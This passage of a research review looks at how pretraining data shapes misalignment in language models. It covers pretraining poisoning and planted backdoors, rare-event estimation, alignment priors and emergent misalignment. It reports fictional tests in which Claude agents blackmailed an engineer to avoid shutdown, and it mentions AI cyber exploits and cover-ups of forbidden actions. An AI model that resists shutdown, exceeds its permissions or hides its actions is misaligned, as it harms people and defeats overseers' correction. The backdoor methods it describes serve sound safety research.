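where $g$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose an altered model raises the probability of every harmful response 100,000-fold, from one in a million overall to 10%. A thousand samples then contain about 100 harmful responses, each with a weight of 0.00001, and the estimate is accurate to within about 10%. If there is a second kind of harmful response that the altered model rarely produces, the estimate will usually be too low.

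Angell and colleagues made such altered models by adding a vector to the target model's internal activations. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling does. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, so they could not verify estimates that were much smaller, including the one in eight million above.

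In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the weights instead, which requires no initial examples of the rare event. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one type of event with a probability below one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, even counting training. The largest model had 2.6 billion parameters, and events simple enough to have known probabilities are not much like harmful behaviour such as an agent deleting someone's data.

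Other recent methods try to approach the event in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses Wu and Hilton's setting and splits the probability into a product of larger ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could consist of nine successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance of success. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished responses that seem likely to end in the event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) looks for rare failures across prompts without using the model's weights.

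These methods could also supply some of the missing training signal. Wu and Hilton note that a developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful event. If the estimate comes from importance sampling over inputs, this amounts to adversarial training, because the method has to find inputs that cause the event. Their less accurate approach extrapolates from the model's internal activations without needing such inputs, so it might eventually help with behaviours that no search can find.

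### Deliberately planted behaviour

Researchers can avoid the difficulty of measuring a rare behaviour by training a model to show it only when a prompt contains a particular cue. The behaviour may be very rare on average, but they can test for it by including the cue in prompts.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters and planted one of four behaviours in 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three behaviours measurably survived SFT and DPO: producing gibberish when cued, repeating a private prompt when cued, and favouring one side in certain comparisons without any cue. The gibberish appeared on up to 100% of cued prompts and survived even when it made up only 0.001% of the data. The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests, did not measurably survive.

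Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a harmful action in 0.1% of their models' pretraining data, then trained the models as software agents (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026). The table shows how often the largest model (4 billion parameters) took the action at least once in 32 attempts at a cued prompt.

| Condition | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type of cue | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
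| Second type of cue | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Without a cue, the models took the action in at most 0.06% of samples. With the first type of cue, the final rate increased with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

The rate was low right after pretraining and rose only when the models learned the conversation format during SFT. But models pretrained on clean data never took the action, even when the prompt contained the cue, so the behaviour came from pretraining.

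Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, got a very different result when they planted harmful compliance during SFT. The behaviour appeared on more than 90% of cued prompts after SFT, but on almost none after DPO or PPO with clean data. They conclude that preference training deactivated the behaviour without eliminating it, because contaminated preference data had a much larger effect on models that had already learned the behaviour in SFT. This shows that the earlier training had a lasting effect, but not that the behaviour would return without further bad data.

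### Why the outcomes differ

The main reason is probably what the clean data covered. All three studies used some or all of Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data in post-training. These data contain many harmful requests, each with a better and a worse response, so they directly oppose harmful compliance. They contain little that would discourage gibberish, repeating a prompt, or harmful actions by a software agent. The clean data also did not include the planted cues, so the reduction in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment must have generalized from ordinary harmful requests to cued ones.

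Coverage cannot explain everything. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, in which safety training failed to remove behaviour planted by fine-tuning. Because the cue often made their models incoherent, Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn harmful compliance properly, which would have left post-training with less to remove.

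A behaviour seems harder to remove the more firmly a model has learned it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, links a behaviour's survival through clean SFT to its initial strength and its compatibility with the clean training. It also reports that later reinforcement learning sometimes made the remaining behaviour more common.

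The studies may disagree partly because they count differently. For the second type of cue, Hu and colleagues report a final rate of 10.5% over 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same rate, that would be 0.35% per attempt. A test with one response per prompt could easily record this as zero.

Planted behaviours are also an imperfect guide to natural ones. Planted examples repeat the same link between cue and response, which probably makes the behaviour easier to learn and harder to remove than harmful behaviour scattered through web text. But natural harmful text may make up far more than 0.1% of a corpus, and nobody can give developers a list of the prompts that trigger the behaviour it teaches.

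## Misaligned dispositions learned in pretraining

Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI systems, from science fiction about machines that turn on their makers to research papers on models that deceive their testers. A base model learns to predict this text, so when a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the likely continuations depend partly on how AI systems behave in those descriptions. Tice and colleagues call the resulting mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour the model's alignment prior.

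One way to picture this is to extend the mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, which Wolf and colleagues used, to many characters $z$:

$$\pi_0(y\mid x) = \sum_z P(z\mid x)\,\pi_0(y\mid x, z),$$

where $P(z\mid x)$ is the probability that the model continues prompt $x$ in character $z$. Suppose the assistant prompt brings up a scheming AI 25% of the time and a trustworthy one otherwise, and only the schemer takes misaligned actions, in 80% of cases. The misalignment rate is 20%. If more text about trustworthy AI cut the schemer's share to 5%, the rate would fall to 4%, although neither character had changed.

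### Four models with different texts about AI

To test whether such text matters, Tice and colleagues pretrained their four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model trained on unfiltered data. For another, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents. The other two models trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic text about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI chose a misaligned action in one model's synthetic texts and an aligned action in the other's, and the texts explained why it avoided the alternative.

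Each of the test's 4,174 questions offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources, and 1,503 from textbook chapters. The team generated synthetic texts only for the article questions, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

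| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment texts added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment texts added | 9% | 6% |

Each score is an average over both orders of the two options, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% is therefore weak evidence of a misaligned disposition, and the 51% could come from a model with no preference. The lower figures are more informative because filtering moved the model away from chance and towards the aligned option, which suggests that ordinary web text about AI makes the misaligned option more likely. Adding alignment texts had a much larger effect than filtering, and that effect carried over to the textbook questions.

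It is less clear how far the effect extends beyond such questions, because the same model wrote both sets in the same format and about similar risks. Two collections of fiction also did much worse than the main alignment texts. One consisted of public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI. The team acknowledges that its main texts may have done better mostly because they resembled the test. On personality questionnaires, the alignment texts lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but barely changed ordinary traits such as extraversion.

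### After identical post-training

All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of article questions, compared with 9% for the model given alignment texts.

The ratio between the two models' odds of misalignment fell from about eight before post-training to about five afterwards. It would have stayed the same if post-training had multiplied both models' odds by the same factor. This suggests that post-training closed only part of the gap, though the comparison is rough because the later figures include the effect of the system prompt.

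Post-training also changed the order of the models, which simple inheritance would not have done. The model given misalignment texts was the worst of the four before post-training, but it ended with a lower rate than the unfiltered model, with or without the system prompt. The best base model's rate rose from 9% to 13% in the team's comparison of training stages, which counts as amplification of a small remaining flaw.

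Tice and colleagues attribute this rise to a mismatch between the safety data and the test. The 150,000 safety examples in SFT and the 26,000 in DPO mostly concern misuse, such as dangerous requests and toxic language, whereas the test covers deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. A long run of training with few relevant examples could easily make the model lose some of what it had learned from the alignment texts. The mismatch also limits the main comparison, because post-training aimed at these risks might have reduced the unfiltered model's rate much further.

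### Can bad text make a flaw easier to remove?

To explain why the model given misalignment texts improved, the team points to earlier work on toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups.

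| Treatment | Clean pretraining | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The 4chan model started more toxic but ended up less toxic under every treatment, though the advantage after SFT was under two points.

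Li and colleagues explain this by how the models represent toxicity. A network with more features than dimensions has to let the directions for different features overlap. If $v_i$ is the unit vector for feature $i$, its entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j\ne i}|v_i\cdot v_j|.$$

In a toy transformer with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, and adding examples of it lowered the entanglement. When entanglement is high, pushing against one feature disturbs others. The results for the larger models fit this account. Simple classifiers detected toxicity from the 4chan model's activations about one percentage point more accurately on average, and they were highly accurate on more of its attention heads.

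The best evidence that toxicity became easier to remove is that weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, while doing less damage to the prediction of ordinary text (a loss of 2.65 compared with 2.88). Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's toxicity to 2.6 but raised its loss to 3.23. The benefit also has a limit, since toxicity after DPO was 26.9 with 15% of the data from 4chan but 29.3 with 20%.

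*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to generate toxicity but also worse at recognizing it.

The same mechanism could explain the result for misaligned AI. Texts in which an AI weighs an aligned action and rejects it might teach a model to tell the two kinds of action apart, and post-training could then use that distinction. But Tice and colleagues did not measure how their models represented misalignment, and two of their other findings fit this explanation poorly. First, adding misalignment texts only near the end of base training could produce an increase in misalignment that lasted through post-training. Perhaps those models saw too few such texts to form a clear representation, since they got about a tenth as many. Second, the misalignment rate of the model given these texts throughout training fell sharply in the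 first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of such texts stayed the same. Its recovery therefore began before post-training, and the team has no explanation for this early drop. With only one training run per condition, some of these differences may be noise.

### Drifting back towards pretrained behaviour

A disposition that post-training has corrected may return when someone trains the model further. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this follows from the sizes of the datasets. Their argument uses the link between prediction and compression. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token that the model gives probability $p$, so reducing the training loss is the same as compressing the data better.

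They treat the model as compressing three datasets together: the pretraining data $D_1$, the much smaller alignment data $D_2$, and a still smaller set $D_3$ from later fine-tuning. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be normalized measures of how well the model compresses the first two. Their theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|},$$

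where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, further fine-tuning should damage the fit to the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as fast. The team compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more.

Suppose 1,000 examples support one habit, a million support another, and fine-tuning adds 100 examples against each. By a simple count, the contrary examples are 9% of the evidence about the first habit and 0.01% of the evidence about the second.

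The theorem warrants caution for several reasons. It assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. The paper also states that a smaller normalized rate means better compression, but its definition of that rate (a constant minus the compression rate) implies the opposite, which would turn the predicted damage into an improvement. More fundamentally, compressing all the data together ignores their order, while real training is sequential. In the experiments on alignment texts, 500 million tokens at the end of base training changed the base model more than 5 billion tokens did when spread throughout, so dataset size cannot be the only factor.

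To test for resistance, the team saved three successive checkpoints during SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' responses (forwards) and later checkpoints on earlier ones' responses (backwards). Training backwards gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. For Llama 2 7B on one general instruction dataset, the loss was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. However, the two directions used different target responses, and the earlier checkpoint's responses may simply have been easier to predict. None of the three checkpoints was the base model, so the test did not measure a return all the way to the pretrained state.

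The team tested for what they call rebound by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost that safety faster, and ended up less safe than models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

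The model's higher starting point could explain why it fell faster, but not why it ended up lower. But the unsafe examples taught unsafe behaviour directly, so a model trained on them would become less safe even if it had no tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data would be a better test of that drift. Tice and colleagues ran a similar test and found that the differences between their models' alignment priors persisted through harmless fine-tuning.

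*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory to argue that fine-tuning examples far from what the aligned model would predict, which produce large gradients, do the most to trigger a return to pretrained behaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data produces broad misbehaviour, which shows how little training can bring out a disposition. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code can give hostile answers to general questions. The code contains no instruction to do this, so the hostility has to come from how the model generalizes. One explanation is that the pretrained model is a mixture of characters, and a character with bad intentions is more likely than a trustworthy one to write insecure code. Each example therefore favours that character, and the model also acts as that character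 on unrelated questions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, add to the evidence that such fine-tuning draws on features already in the model. They compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models, including emergently misaligned ones, with the same neurons in the base models, and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had. In that sense, the broad misbehaviour comes partly from pretraining and is amplified by fine-tuning, even if the base model rarely showed it.

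Tice and colleagues found that adding alignment texts to pretraining did not protect models from the effects of later fine-tuning on harmful data. A rough calculation suggests why. If fine-tuning worked like Bayesian updating, each example that a misaligned character was twice as likely to produce as an aligned one would double the odds of the misaligned character. The alignment texts had reduced the base model's odds of a misaligned choice about eightfold, so three such examples would cancel the reduction, and a harmful dataset may contain thousands. Gradient training does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but that many examples would probably still outweigh a modest change in the starting odds.

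Developers have had more success changing the fine-tuning itself. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an instruction to misbehave, which developers leave out when people use the model. Because the instruction already explains the bad answers, those answers are weaker evidence of a bad character.

### When post-training corrects a disposition

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a misaligned disposition in its models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models acting as autonomous agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team considered whether safety training had rewarded this behaviour, whether the behaviour had generalized from other training, or whether safety training had left a gap in which the model fell back on its pretraining prior. They think the third explanation is largely responsible.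 Nearly all the safety data at the time consisted of ordinary chats without tool use.

Two findings support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if safety training had attached good behaviour to one character. Training the underlying base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI also reduced misalignment, even though the stories did not target these scenarios. However, reducing misalignment by changing the model's prior does not prove that the prior caused it. The team also argues that reinforcement learning cannot have caused the misalignment, because misalignment kept falling during it. But those runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so they are weak evidence about the rest of Claude's training.

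The most direct remedy was SFT on dilemmas like those in the test. The table gives the average rate of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| SFT data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, aligned actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, aligned actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
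| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Every example in the first set of dilemmas showed an aligned action, yet misalignment fell by only a third. To get responses with more ethical reasoning, the team gave the model that wrote them extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules, then deleted the instructions before training. The advice data worked as well with far fewer tokens, although in it the user faces the dilemma and the model takes no action. Answer quality mattered a great deal here too. The misalignment rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

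The advice data also generalized better. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test lowered the test score without improving results on a separate automated audit. Such training is risky because it hides a problem that the test would otherwise reveal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

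Another remedy imitates pretraining by training a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories before ordinary chat training. When Anthropic tried this, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in a smaller model the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. Fiction had worked poorly in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, but Claude models are much more capable, and many of Anthropic's stories explained a character's reasons for acting well, which may have made the lesson easier to generalize. Even so, the trained models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so they had not fully connected the character in the documents with the one that answers users.

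*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for Anthropic's interpretability team seven months later, is less optimistic. Lindsey says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions cyber exploits by Claude and other AI systems against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. By then, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods have not been enough on their own.

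The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training generalized badly, and they do not claim their better methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards. Their strongest results come from a few scenarios. Lindsey describes a wider range of behaviour, but without a controlled comparison.

Post-training seems to generalize fairly well when developers know which failure they want to correct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But each of these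 failures has a public benchmark, and developers lack such a benchmark for a disposition they have not yet noticed.

### Pretraining, its last tenth, or post-training

Tice and colleagues also compared adding alignment texts throughout base training, only during midtraining (the last 9%), and in a short extra run afterward. The table shows misalignment on article questions for base models with filtered data, and average scores on seven capability benchmarks for post-trained models with unfiltered data.

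| Alignment texts added | Tokens to train | Base misalignment | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | About 550 billion | 4.2% | 0.45 |
| Midtraining only | 50 billion | 2.3% | 0.47 |
| Extra run after midtraining | 1 billion | 2.8% | 0.47 |

Without alignment texts, the misalignment rate was 31% and the capability score was 0.49. In base models, adding the texts late reduced misalignment at least as much as including them throughout training, and it reduced capability less on average. However, the late versions lost six points on MMLU, compared with two for the version that had the texts throughout. After post-training, early texts had a small advantage. With unfiltered data, misalignment was 13.2% when the texts were included throughout training and 15.2% when they were added in the extra run.

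The difference in compute is far larger. If compute rises in proportion to tokens, midtraining takes about 1,800 of a full run's 20,000 GPU-hours, and the extra run takes about 36. (The paper describes the extra run as the final 1% of base training, but its billion tokens are only about 0.2%.) Developers who already have a base model could therefore get most of the benefit without pretraining again, although they would still have to generate the texts.

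Post-training on ethical advice needs even less data, at three million tokens, but its results are not directly comparable because they come from a much more capable model and a different test. The experiment with the 6.9-billion-parameter models is also biased towards pretraining, since its post-training data barely covered the relevant risks. Post-training the unfiltered model on the advice data would show how much of the remaining gap comes from pretraining and how much from poorly targeted post-training.

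Tice and colleagues suggest that intervening during pretraining may be useful even if targeted post-training could match the final score. A model that enters post-training with a misaligned goal might behave well only to avoid having that goal changed, and training would then reward the pretence. A model that starts closer to the intended values might be less likely to do this, but the team did not test the idea, and its models were too weak to show such behaviour.
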